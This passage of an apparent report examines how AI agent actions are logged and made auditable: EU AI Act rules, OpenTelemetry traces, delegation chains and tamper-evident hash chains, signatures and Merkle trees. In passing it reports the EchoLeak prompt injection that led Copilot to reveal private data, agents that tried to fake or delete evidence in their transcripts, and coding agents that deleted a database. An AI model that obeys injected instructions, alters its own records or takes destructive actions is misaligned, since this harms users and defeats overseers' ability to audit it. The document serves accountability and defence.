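| Logs must be immutable, hashed or digitally signed. | Article 12 names no method of protection, cryptographic or otherwise. |
| Logs must include recorded reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. | None of the logging articles mentions it. |
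| Companies must store every prompt and reply. | The system must be able to record events relevant to the three purposes. |
| Companies may always delete logs after six months. | Six months is the usual minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. |

A provider may still have good reasons to do some of these things, and may need to log particular content, such as certain prompts, to achieve one of Article 12's purposes. But a supplier that says Article 12 requires digital signatures is overstating the law.

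The Act's most serious omission for accountability is that it doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but mainly against unauthorised third parties, and a court may be more worried about tampering by the company that keeps the log. The Act addresses that risk mainly through fines for companies that supply incorrect or misleading information to an authority. But someone would first have to notice that the log was wrong, and Article 12 does not require a log that would reveal it.

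### The unfinished standards

Two technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, is an international project that European standards bodies plan to adopt. Its stated scope is common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The other standard, prEN 18229-1, is a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

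AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, listed both as under development in December 2025. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more transparency in the wider programme to develop EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Companies do not have to follow these standards. If they follow a harmonised standard, authorities presume that their system complies with the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Following the ISO text alone would not create this presumption. A designer who needs a log now can use the drafts for ideas about structure, but they may not settle how to record who authorised an action.

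### A worked example from Spain

AESIA's non-binding guide to record-keeping uses the example of a company with a system that evaluates employees for promotion, which is high-risk for much the same reason as the screening agent. The company first establishes why it needs a record, in this case to show that the system does not discriminate. It then sets objectives, such as detecting bias and checking that decisions rest on criteria relevant to the job. After that, it decides the scope of the record, chooses the fields and names the people responsible.

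The guide suggests logging the time of each action and the user who took it, the candidates' profiles, their scores with the assessors' comments, the decision and its justification, and any alerts about discriminatory patterns. It also suggests having the records captured by an independent professional who neither develops nor administers the system.

Suppose the system scores one employee at 61 and a colleague at 58, and their manager promotes the colleague. For accountability, a reviewer could use these fields to compare the two profiles, identify the manager and read her reasons. An engineer debugging the system could use the same scores to look for bias across hundreds of employees.

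It would still leave gaps. The manager whose decision is in question wrote the justification herself. No field shows who chose the scoring criteria, or whether she had authority to depart from the ranking. The example also omits the model version, although the guide includes it in a longer general list of possible contents. A company that copied only the example might be unable to tell which version produced the 61.

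In that general list, a regulator combines debugging and accountability. The list includes processor load and error rates, which interest engineers, as well as user authorisation and whatever the record needs to serve as evidence. Most of this is advice, because the Act itself prescribes only the fields that AESIA's examples give for remote biometric identification. The guide predates the 2026 changes, and AESIA has said it will update it.

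### Whether these logs can serve both uses

Each of Article 12's purposes involves both engineering and oversight. A provider that monitors its screening agent after sale will study errors and falling accuracy, much as it would when debugging, but it must do so to check that the agent still complies with the law. An employer that monitors the agent in use may find a fault for the provider to fix, or a danger that the employer must report to a regulator. A log of model versions helps an engineer explain a change in behaviour and helps an authority decide whether the system needs a new assessment.

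Article 12 requires a system to be able to make logs. Companies must keep those logs under Articles 19 and 26(6), and providers must show them to authorities under Article 21. The Act is therefore written on the assumption that engineers and regulators will share at least some records. It does not require a single store, so a provider could comply by copying selected events from its debugging traces into a separate log.

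But none of the three purposes is to establish who was responsible for a particular outcome. The screening agent could log the time, the applicant's reference number, the score, the model version and any errors, and this might well be enough to monitor its performance. If a rejected applicant then alleges that the agent marked her down for taking a career break, and the log does not show where that criterion came from, nobody can tell from it whether the provider built it in, a recruiter typed it into the instructions or the model inferred it from past hiring decisions. Who is responsible depends on which of these happened, and it would be the employer in only some cases. The log could comply with Article 12 without showing where the criterion came from.

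Logs are only one of the records the Act requires. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, and deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. By combining these documents with the log, an investigator might identify who was supposed to supervise the agent. But general documentation will rarely show who typed a particular instruction on a particular day, and if the log does not show it either, the investigator has to depend on what people remember.

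### Logging rules outside the EU

Two sets of American rules address weaknesses in the AI Act's approach, though neither is specific to agents. Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This covers the data that goes into such a system and its results, so it would include an applicant's score. The period is eight times the AI Act's minimum and gives a rejected applicant more time to complain before the data can be deleted. However, the rule covers only keeping records and does not require the system to log its intermediate steps.

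Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires firms that trade securities for clients to keep certain records, including business communications with clients. They must store these either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail that shows every change and deletion and, where applicable, who made it. If a broker's AI agent emailed a client, the rule could cover the email but might not cover the tool calls that led to it. Unlike Article 12, the rule requires protection against later alteration, but it covers a narrower set of records.

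## Capturing what a debugging trace leaves out

The AI Act leaves providers to choose which events to log, so many will probably start with what their tracing software already records. Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions mainly records the order, timing and outcome of an agent's steps. A forum usually also needs to know what a message contained, who approved it and on whose authority the agent acted.

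### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

OpenTelemetry defines a type of span for each common operation, including the three in the retailer's trace, creating an agent, and searching a collection of documents. Version 1.41 added a type for a whole workflow, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

*A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing tool built on OpenTelemetry's spans, explains that engineers can use durations to find delays, statuses to find failures, and separate spans to see where two runs diverged. It also claims that the links between spans record how one step caused another, but this is only partly true. In the retailer's trace, every step has the whole run as its parent, so nothing connects the address in the second draft to the file it came from. Nian and colleagues likewise criticize traces for recording what each step did but not what it relied on.

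The conventions give each attribute a requirement level. Only the type of operation is always required on the span for a tool call. The tool's name is recommended, and its arguments and results are opt-in, as are the model's instructions, messages and replies. By default, the retailer's trace would show that the agent opened customer files but not whose files they were.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* justifies this default by noting that such text is sensitive and often large. Storing it with the telemetry can be expensive, conflict with regulations, and expose users' data to engineers who should not see it. For systems in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it on the span. The retailer could then let all its engineers see the spans but only a few people read the emails. OpenTelemetry has not yet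 documented a common way to write these references, so an outside investigator may need the operator's help to follow them.

Some attributes could mislead an outsider. For example, the tracing software only infers which company provides the model. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the provider attribute may be `openai` when another company hosts the model. The retailer's engineers know who their supplier is, but a regulator relying on the trace might send its questions to the wrong company.

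Attribute names also change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry tells existing tracing software to keep using the older conventions by default. Someone searching two years of traces may therefore have to look for both names. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they had no official release there by 21 August.

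As of April 2026, the attribute lists for agents and tools had no field for an approval, the person the agent acted for, or the authority that person gave it. Operators can add their own attributes, but each will choose different names.

### Sampling, truncation and expiry

Engineers often keep only a sample of traces because storing all of them is expensive and they rarely learn anything from the rest. Suppose the retailer keeps traces for a random 10% of runs, and a defect leaks a different customer's address in each of 50 runs. The chance that the engineers have at least one of those traces is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, which is plenty for debugging. But each of the 50 customers has a 90% chance that no trace of her case exists.

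Engineers can improve on random sampling by waiting until a run ends and keeping every run with an error. This rule would have saved the retailer's trace, but only because the policy check happened to block the first draft. If the check had missed the address both times, the run would have had no errors, and the retailer would probably have discarded the trace.

A complete trace is even less likely to survive when several companies are involved. Suppose the retailer, the supplier of its agent and a courier each record their own part of every run, and each independently keeps 10% of its records. The chance that all three parts of a run survive is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In about 73% of runs, nobody keeps anything. The companies could raise the share of complete traces to 10% by having the first one pass on its sampling decision and the others follow it. This requires no extra storage, but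 the companies have to agree to it.

OpenTelemetry offers a partial remedy. It recommends that software that uploads message text to a separate store run whether or not the span is sampled. An operator could then keep the text from every run, but would have to save enough identifiers with each message to identify its run.

Truncation causes subtler losses. Storage systems limit the size of an attribute, and the conventions allow tracing software to shorten individual messages. If the retailer kept only the first 500 characters of each email, the record could omit an address that came after a long apology.

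When a task runs long, the harness may also shorten the model's own prompt by replacing older messages with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. If a summary had dropped an instruction telling the retailer's agent not to mention other customers, the harness would be at fault as much as the model. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record which constraints each summary kept or dropped, which would help both the engineer and the forum.

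Finally, traces expire. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. The paper recommends that companies set a default retention period, extend it when somebody needs to investigate, and set longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases.

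### The five conditions of auditability

An operator that avoids all these losses still has to decide what to record. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor would want to reach, which covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. They derive one condition of auditability from each of these five parts, with two metrics per condition.

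The last column of the table applies the metrics to the retailer's default trace, assuming four relevant actions: opening the files, the blocked attempt to send, the approval and the final email. To reconstruct an action, the auditor needs to know which tool was used, when, and with what arguments. The run has six phases (reading, drafting, the block, redrafting, approval and sending) and two rules: the agent may use only listed tools, and an employee must approve every email.

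| Condition | Auditor's question | Metrics | Retailer's default trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields present for those actions. | 3 of 4 actions (75%), each with 2 of 3 fields (67%) |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases that appear. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in time or steps. | 5 of 6 phases (83%), with a gap of one step |
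| Policy checkability | Is compliance decidable? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it. | 1 of 2 rules (50%) |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered. | 0 of 4 actions |
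| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digital signatures). Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record. | Level 0, if engineers can edit it unnoticed |

The first two rows look respectable, although the trace lacks the approval and the entire text of the email. Record fidelity gives every field the same weight, but a single missing step can be the most important one. A designer should therefore check which items are missing as well as the percentages.

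To count as auditable, a system must reach minimum scores and stay within a maximum gap burden, all set by the operator. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost do not affect the result. Nian and colleagues admit that they offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and an operator could pass by choosing lenient ones.

They also point out that phase coverage does not show whether a missing phase never happened or just wasn't recorded. If a trace contains no approval, the email may not have needed one, or the harness may have failed to log it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may resolve this. The retailer could also have the harness write "approval not required" instead of leaving a blank.

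### What one missing field does

Nobody can check a rule that requires approval if the record has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues prove that the same holds for any structural rule, meaning one that a program can check against a record. Another of their examples is a rule that forbids external network calls after an agent accesses a certain class of data, unless the agent sanitises the data first. If a field needed to decide such a rule is missing from all the relevant steps, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate".

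The retailer requires an employee to approve every email before the agent sends it. To check compliance, an auditor needs the email's identifier, a record of the approval, and the times of approval and sending. A good record might show that employee 17 approved email 2 at 20.1 seconds and that the agent sent it at 20.7 seconds, which would mean the retailer followed its rule for that email.

Without the approval field and its time, the trace would look the same if nobody had seen the email or if the employee had approved it an hour after it went out. The nine-second span suggests that a person was involved, but a slow mail server would leave the same trace.

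Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from what "necessary" means. It is useful in practice because it implies that designers should write down the rules first and derive the fields from them. The result applies only to the record in question. The approval software may keep its own log, and the employee can still give evidence.

More seriously, the proposition covers only structural rules. Nian and colleagues say it does not cover, for example, a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, which is close to the rule the retailer broke. If the record contained the email's text, a program could search it for the second customer's exact address, but it would probably miss a description such as "the house with the blue door opposite the school". An auditor might therefore confirm that the retailer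 followed its approval procedure and still need a person to judge whether the email was acceptable.

There is some evidence that missing fields are a problem in practice. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more with the rules than flag risky types of action.

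### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their wider argument with two main pieces of evidence. The first is a code scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It found 617 security problems, 269 of which the scanner classed as critical. About 64% involved tools that don't check what the model sends them.

Nian and colleagues use these security findings only as a proxy for poor auditability, arguing that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project could have insecure tools and excellent logs. The count of 617 may also be too high. When they scanned another project, OpenClaw, the scanner classed 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plugins. The same rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a reason to treat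 617 as a rough number.

Better evidence comes from Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records each call's arguments, result and decision in a signed log. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At that rate, it would add about 25 milliseconds to the retailer's 22-second run with three tool calls. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

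This shows that an operator can record approvals and policy decisions without noticeably slowing an agent. It does not address the cost of storing the records or the privacy of the people in them. Aegis also records which agent made a call more reliably than it records which people and agents passed the task to that agent.

The scanner and Aegis both come from Nian and colleagues' own group, as does a third tool for identifying which agent wrote a text when the logs are missing. They acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not audited any single deployed system against all five conditions or examined any commercial agents.

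### Why traces do not reveal the delegation chain

Before any action occurs, an agent's authority may pass through several people and other agents, a sequence called the delegation chain. Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs and traces cannot reconstruct this chain. Both authors work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis software.

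They define a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a person or service gives to an agent. A trace groups a step with the steps it triggers. The retailer's support manager might authorise the agent once, and thousands of traces could follow. One trace could also contain several delegations if the agent hands part of its work to a second agent with narrower permissions.

In one of their examples, an agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary in the channel and writes a report. The five steps happen close together, but each has its own trace. An investigator could group them by time and find one task, by tool and find two, or by trace and find five, and the logs would be consistent with any of these counts.

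The general proof applies to any log of at least two events that has no field identifying the delegation. The events can be assigned to two delegations in more than one way, and the log is the same whichever assignment is correct, so nobody can recover the correct one from the log. Another example in the paper, with six events, does not illustrate this, because its two supposedly different assignments group the events in the same way. The proof does not rely on that example.

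The proof assumes that the log has no delegation field, so it is an argument for adding one, and OpenTelemetry can already carry extra labels from one service to the next. Mishra and Sharad reply that a label is not enough. It needs a link to the delegation it came from, or nobody can follow the chain through a second agent. Somebody trustworthy also has to assign the label, because a faulty or malicious agent could attach its actions to another person's delegation. An empty field could mean either that there was no delegation or that the data is missing.

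Their solution is a gateway between the agent and its tools, which gives every event seven mandatory fields:

- the time
- an identifier for the event
- an identifier for the delegation
- the person who originally gave the authority
- the agent
- the tool
- the kind of action, in a vocabulary common to all tools, such as "read", "write" or "share".

Optional fields include the parent delegation, the resource involved, its sensitivity, the recipient and whether information left the organisation. Making the parent optional is odd, since the delegation chain depends on it. For example, if the retailer's agent asked a courier's agent where the parcel went, the courier's events would need a parent identifier to lead back to the retailer. If the gateway can't determine the delegation, it marks the field as unknown. The gateway doesn't need to read prompts or messages.

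Mishra and Sharad tested ways of grouping events in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents worked on parallel tasks, and 4% when they retried often. It recovered all of them in a workflow with several cooperating agents, but only because the simulation happened to give each delegation a single connected trace. The results for more elaborate grouping methods are hard to use because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent. The gateway scores perfectly by design on the events it covers, because it records which delegation each event belongs to.

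In a small deployment, the extra fields increased each record from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. At that size, a million runs with three tool calls each would take up less than two gigabytes. Storage and delay are therefore poor reasons to record these fields for only a sample of runs, even if the retailer samples the text of its messages.

The gateway cannot record an action that bypasses it, and its records don't establish what anyone intended. If hidden instructions in a customer's message tricked the agent into opening another file, the record would still correctly place that action under the support manager's delegation, but that wouldn't make the manager responsible for the trick.

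### What incident investigators need

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the information that would confirm them. The cause may lie in the system, such as a badly written instruction or faulty harness code, or in the context, such as a web page with hidden commands. The agent may also have overlooked something or misunderstood the task. Investigators therefore need activity logs, documentation of the system and sometimes access to it, and information about the tools.

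They recommend that an incident report should contain redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and system, settings such as the random seed, and a description of each tool. The company should keep more sensitive material in case investigators ask for it:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and every part of the harness
- a log of changes to the model, its training and the harness
- how the agent gained access to each tool, including whose credentials it used
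- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

A trace rarely includes the last item. The retailer may have corrected the second customer's file since the leak, but an investigator would want to know what the file contained when the agent opened it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete inputs and outputs by default, while OpenTelemetry recommends that tracing software store none unless the operator opts in. Each recommendation is reasonable for its purpose, but a company that accepts its tracing software's defaults will be following OpenTelemetry's.

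Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to show how missing information hinders an investigation. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal private data. Public advisories described the attack, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's recorded reasoning. They would also need the history of Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

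The purpose here is mainly to prevent further incidents, as in aviation, so the list suits an engineer's needs better than a court's. It has no separate entry for approvals. An investigator with everything on it might be able to explain why the retailer's agent wrote the email without knowing who allowed it to be sent.

### Which fields each use needs

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that having a log means having enough evidence. He cites three incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents took destructive actions, including one in which an agent on the Replit platform deleted a database. The public accounts document what the agents did, but no single record shows under what rules anyone had authorised those actions. The companies may hold unpublished records, so the incidents illustrate the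 problem without showing how common it is.

His remedy is to check the evidence against each question separately, which also requires a suitable level of detail. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) suggests that records of whole runs are enough for a coarse audit, while debugging needs records of individual steps. A coarse audit would not be enough for a complaint like the second customer's, because her case depends on the text of one email, which is a single argument of a tool call.

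Operators can add many of the missing fields to the trace itself. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record that includes the responsible person, the approval's identifier and the number of times the agent has used that approval. Without the count, one approval click might cover two emails. They want the harness to write the record, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and the harness can send these records as ordinary spans. In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, their records helped locate the causes and revealed violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. This suggests that some fields added for accountability will also help engineers.

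The table combines these proposals. "Both" means that engineers and forums each have a regular use for the field, though they may need different amounts of detail. The last column shows how OpenTelemetry's conventions treated each field as of April 2026.

| Field | Needed for | Use in debugging | Use in accountability | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and order of steps | Both | Find the step that failed or took too long | Show whether the approval came before the email | Yes |
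| Versions of the agent and model | Both | Reproduce the failure | Establish which version acted | Yes, if available |
| Tool name | Both | Find the faulty tool | Identify what the agent did | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and results | Both | See what went wrong in the call | Show whose file the agent opened and what it sent | Opt-in |
| Instructions, messages and replies | Both | Rerun the task and compare the output | Show who asked for what | Opt-in |
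| Blocked attempts and policy decisions | Both | Correct the policy check | Distinguish a clean run from a way round the rule | Error type only |
| State of the tool or file at the time | Both | Recreate the conditions | Show what information the agent had | No field |
| Token counts | Debugging | Control cost and prompt length | Rarely relevant | Recommended |
| Temperature and random seed | Debugging | Make a rerun more similar | Relevant only if an expert reruns the agent | Temperature recommended; seed if used |
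| Approval: who, when and what they saw | Accountability | Improve the approval screen | Decide whether the retailer followed its rule | No field |
| Person who gave the authority | Accountability | Rarely relevant | Identify who may have to answer | No field |
| Delegation and its parent | Accountability | Follow work between agents | Trace authority back to its source | No field |
| Limits of the authority | Accountability | Find excessive permissions | Decide whether the agent exceeded them | No field |
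| Version of the rule in force | Accountability | Reproduce a policy decision | Judge the action by the rule that applied then | No field |
| Person affected | Accountability | Rarely relevant | Know whom to notify and who can complain | No field |
| Protection against later changes | Accountability | Rarely relevant | Show that nobody has altered the record unnoticed | No field |

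## Making the record trustworthy to outsiders

An engineer can work from a trace that her colleagues can edit, because she can check doubtful entries against the system itself. Their edits may help her if they correct a wrong clock or remove duplicate spans. The second customer can't check entries this way, and an ordinary database can look the same whether or not somebody has changed it. This also hurts an honest retailer, which could not disprove an accusation of tampering.

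### Who might alter the record

The operator has the most obvious motive to alter the record. The retailer's most damaging entry is probably the blocked first draft, because it shows that the retailer's own software had flagged the address before the email went out. A manager with database access could delete that entry in seconds. An intruder may also want to alter the record to hide how she got in and what she took.

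The agent may also be able to change its own trace if the harness stores it where the agent's tools can write. An independent investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts (cited in Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*).

These threats need different defences. For example, a secret key can stop an intruder who doesn't have it, but the operator usually owns the key. The methods below make the record tamper-evident, but they don't prevent changes.

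### Chaining the entries together

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns any data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

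Here e(i) is entry number i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The table shows three entries from the retailer's run and what happens if somebody rewrites the second. The four-character hashes are invented. A real hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, is 32 bytes long.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent drafts email 1 | 8c21 | Agent drafts email 1 | 8c21 |
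| 2 | Policy check blocks email 1 | 41fe | Policy check passes email 1 | b35a |
| 3 | Employee 17 approves email 2 | d907 | Employee 17 approves email 2 | 6e18 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets b35a for entry 2, which does not match the stored 41fe. Entry 3's hash no longer matches either, although nobody changed its text. But a careful forger would replace both stored hashes with the recomputed ones, making the chain consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original d907 would notice.

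The end of the chain is even weaker. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test that tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry could expose the change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) claims that replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the auditor has a later hash or knows from another source how long the log should be.

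The recorder also has to put every event into one standard form before hashing it. Otherwise, two programs that write the same event with its fields in different orders will get different hashes, and an intact record will look altered.

### Signatures and changing keys

The recorder can digitally sign each hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can edit the log can also recompute the hashes, but she can't sign the new ones without the private key.

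A valid signature shows only that somebody with the key signed the record. The October 2026 technical report on *NovaFabric* therefore describes a separate rating for how firmly a key is tied to a known identity. It also warns that if a package of evidence includes the key used to check it, a successful check proves only that the contents are consistent with one another. The second customer would need to get the retailer's public key from a source other than the package.

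An intruder who steals the private key can re-sign the whole history. Bellare and Yee proposed changing the key repeatedly so that a break-in doesn't let the intruder forge earlier entries, a property they called forward integrity. In a simple version, the recorder protects each entry with a secret key, computes the next key as k(i+1) = H(k(i)), and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds k(500) and can fake that entry and every later one. She can still delete earlier entries, but she can't write convincing replacements because computing k(499) from k(500) would require reversing the hash function, which nobody can do. An auditor needs the first key to check the log, so someone has to keep it safe on another machine.

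Forward integrity assumes that the recorder was honest until the break-in. It does little to restrain the retailer, which could keep a copy of the first key.

### Hash trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat whoever keeps the log as untrusted from the start. Auditors regularly demand proof that old entries are still there. With a hash chain, such proofs are slow to check because the auditor has to go through every entry between the one in question and the latest hash.

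A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes the proofs short. The recorder hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four entries. To prove that entry 3 belongs to such a log, the recorder gives the auditor the entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other two hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

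Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype produced a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events, where a chain might require 800 MB.

The tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Without this proof, a dishonest retailer could publish a valid root every day and still alter earlier entries between roots.

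The short proof is more useful to an outsider who should not see the whole log than to an auditor who has it. The auditor can recompute the root from a million stored hashes in about 1.2 to 2 seconds, according to the *NovaFabric* technical report. For an outsider such as the second customer, the retailer could show her the entry about her file and prove that it belongs to the log, without giving her thousands of entries about other people.

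Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." If the retailer knows nobody will ask for a proof, the tree gives it no reason to be honest.

### Publishing the latest hash

The operator can still rebuild the whole chain or tree and sign it again. To rule this out, it must give the latest hash to someone outside its control before any dispute arises. The retailer might send its root to an outside auditor every hour. If it later rewrote the blocked draft, the new root would not match the auditor's copy.

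Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. Two organisations that have agreed on an intermediary could use a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time, or a public transparency log, which anyone can check. They recommend a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The second customer has made no such agreement with the retailer, but this may matter less when a court or regulator can decide for both sides which service to trust.

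The paper estimates that publishing a root after every 100 events, for a total of 100,000 events, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. It bases these estimates on the measured amount of computation and assumed prices. At one event per second, the operator has up to 100 seconds to rewrite recent entries freely. Publishing less often is cheaper but lengthens this period, and a dishonest operator could also delay publication.

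The outside party may be dishonest too. Whoever runs a public log could show one version to the retailer and another to the customer's lawyer. Crosby and Wallach's auditors guard against this by comparing the hashes they received. In some newer logs, independent witnesses sign each root before anyone relies on it.

If the retailer loses the entry, or has to delete it because it contains personal data, the published hash survives, but nobody can recover the email from it.

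### Four designs from 2026

Several 2026 designs combine these methods for AI agents. They use established cryptography and differ mainly in where they capture events and how much they have been tested.

| Design | Where it captures events | What its authors measured | What they concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | At a gateway between the agent and its tools | Median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging. The full system detected all four kinds of tampering tested. | Actions that bypass the gateway go unrecorded, and entries written after an intruder takes over the machine may be false. |
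| *NovaFabric* | Through hooks in the running program, or a proxy. In the version for computer clusters, a separate collector signs the events. | The system detected all three kinds of tampering tested. On average, its records contained 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for. | Whoever holds the key can sign a false record, and the capture figures come from the system's own records. |
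| Brömme | At an audit gateway that numbers and links events (proposed) | Nothing, as this is a position paper. | A compromised recorder could replace an event with a harmless one before hashing it. |
| Ojewale and colleagues | During training, deployment and use, and where people approve a release | Nothing, though they built a working prototype. | The log shows the order of events but not what caused them. |

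Protecting a trace adds too little delay to be a reason not to do it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system takes about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging, although roughly one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder is closing a batch. Each event takes up 512 bytes instead of 272. Most of the test events were synthetic, but a replay of 38 real steps by a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

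In the same paper, the researchers searched for one policy decision in a simulated incident. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the structured record returned only the correct one. Plain text search is a weak baseline, and the improvement came from the record's separate fields for approvals, policy decisions and delegation, not from the cryptography. Still, the result supports Shah and Kathrotia's finding that fields added for accountability can also help engineers.

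Unlike the rest, Ojewale and colleagues' log focuses on the agent's release. It could show who approved version 2.3 of the support agent, what tests that version had passed and whether anybody had waived a requirement, but it would not normally show who approved the email. A forum might need both this log and a record of the agent's actions, because the retailer may be at fault for releasing the agent as well as for what the agent did.

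The software that checks the evidence can also have defects. The *NovaFabric* technical report discloses that one of the system's verification services used to report altered evidence packages as valid, though the developers have since fixed this. An opposing party would be wise to check the evidence with software that the operator did not supply. NovaFabric's evidence packages are meant to allow this, but as of September 2026 nobody had tried it with an independently written program.

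### An unaltered record may still be false or incomplete

All of these methods apply only after an entry exists, so they can't show that it was true when written. Suppose a fault in the retailer's approval screen approved every email after ten seconds. The harness would write "employee 17 approves email 2", and the chain, the signature and the published root would all preserve this false statement. Brömme distinguishes the integrity of a record from the authenticity of its capture, and notes that hashing establishes only integrity.

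A valid seal also does not prove that a record is complete. An early version of NovaFabric recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals in any real run, because of a programming error that produced no warning. Its records could still have carried valid seals. The developer found the gap by comparing each record with a list of what it should contain. After the fixes, records contained an average of 65% of the listed items. The shortfall includes kinds of evidence that the system cannot yet capture, so it does not mean that 35% of events were lost. The records contained all 130 expected model calls and all 430 expected calls through one common tool protocol.

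It is hard for an auditor to rule out a second log. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, only an outside hash exposed a rival version of the log, because both versions were internally consistent. But checking against an outside hash works only when the auditor knows which published hashes belong to the operator. A retailer could run two recorders under different identities, publish hashes from both, and disclose whichever log looked better after a complaint. To prevent this, the retailer would have to commit publicly to one recorder in advance, and even then it could keep a private log.

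### Partial remedies

One improvement is to capture events somewhere the agent can't interfere. A gateway can record each call even if hidden instructions have taken control of the agent, but the operator can switch it off or route some calls around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can certify which software it has loaded. An outsider could then check that the retailer was using a published version. They leave this for future work and admit that it would make bypassing the gateway harder but not impossible.

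Numbering the entries exposes some omissions. If the log goes from 41 to 43, the auditor knows that an entry is missing and can ask for it. But numbering doesn't reveal events that never reached the recorder, because they were never assigned a number. Brömme also suggests checking the log against a list of expected events from an independent source. For example, the retailer's email provider could report how many emails it handled on a given day, and an auditor could check that the log contains the same number of approvals.

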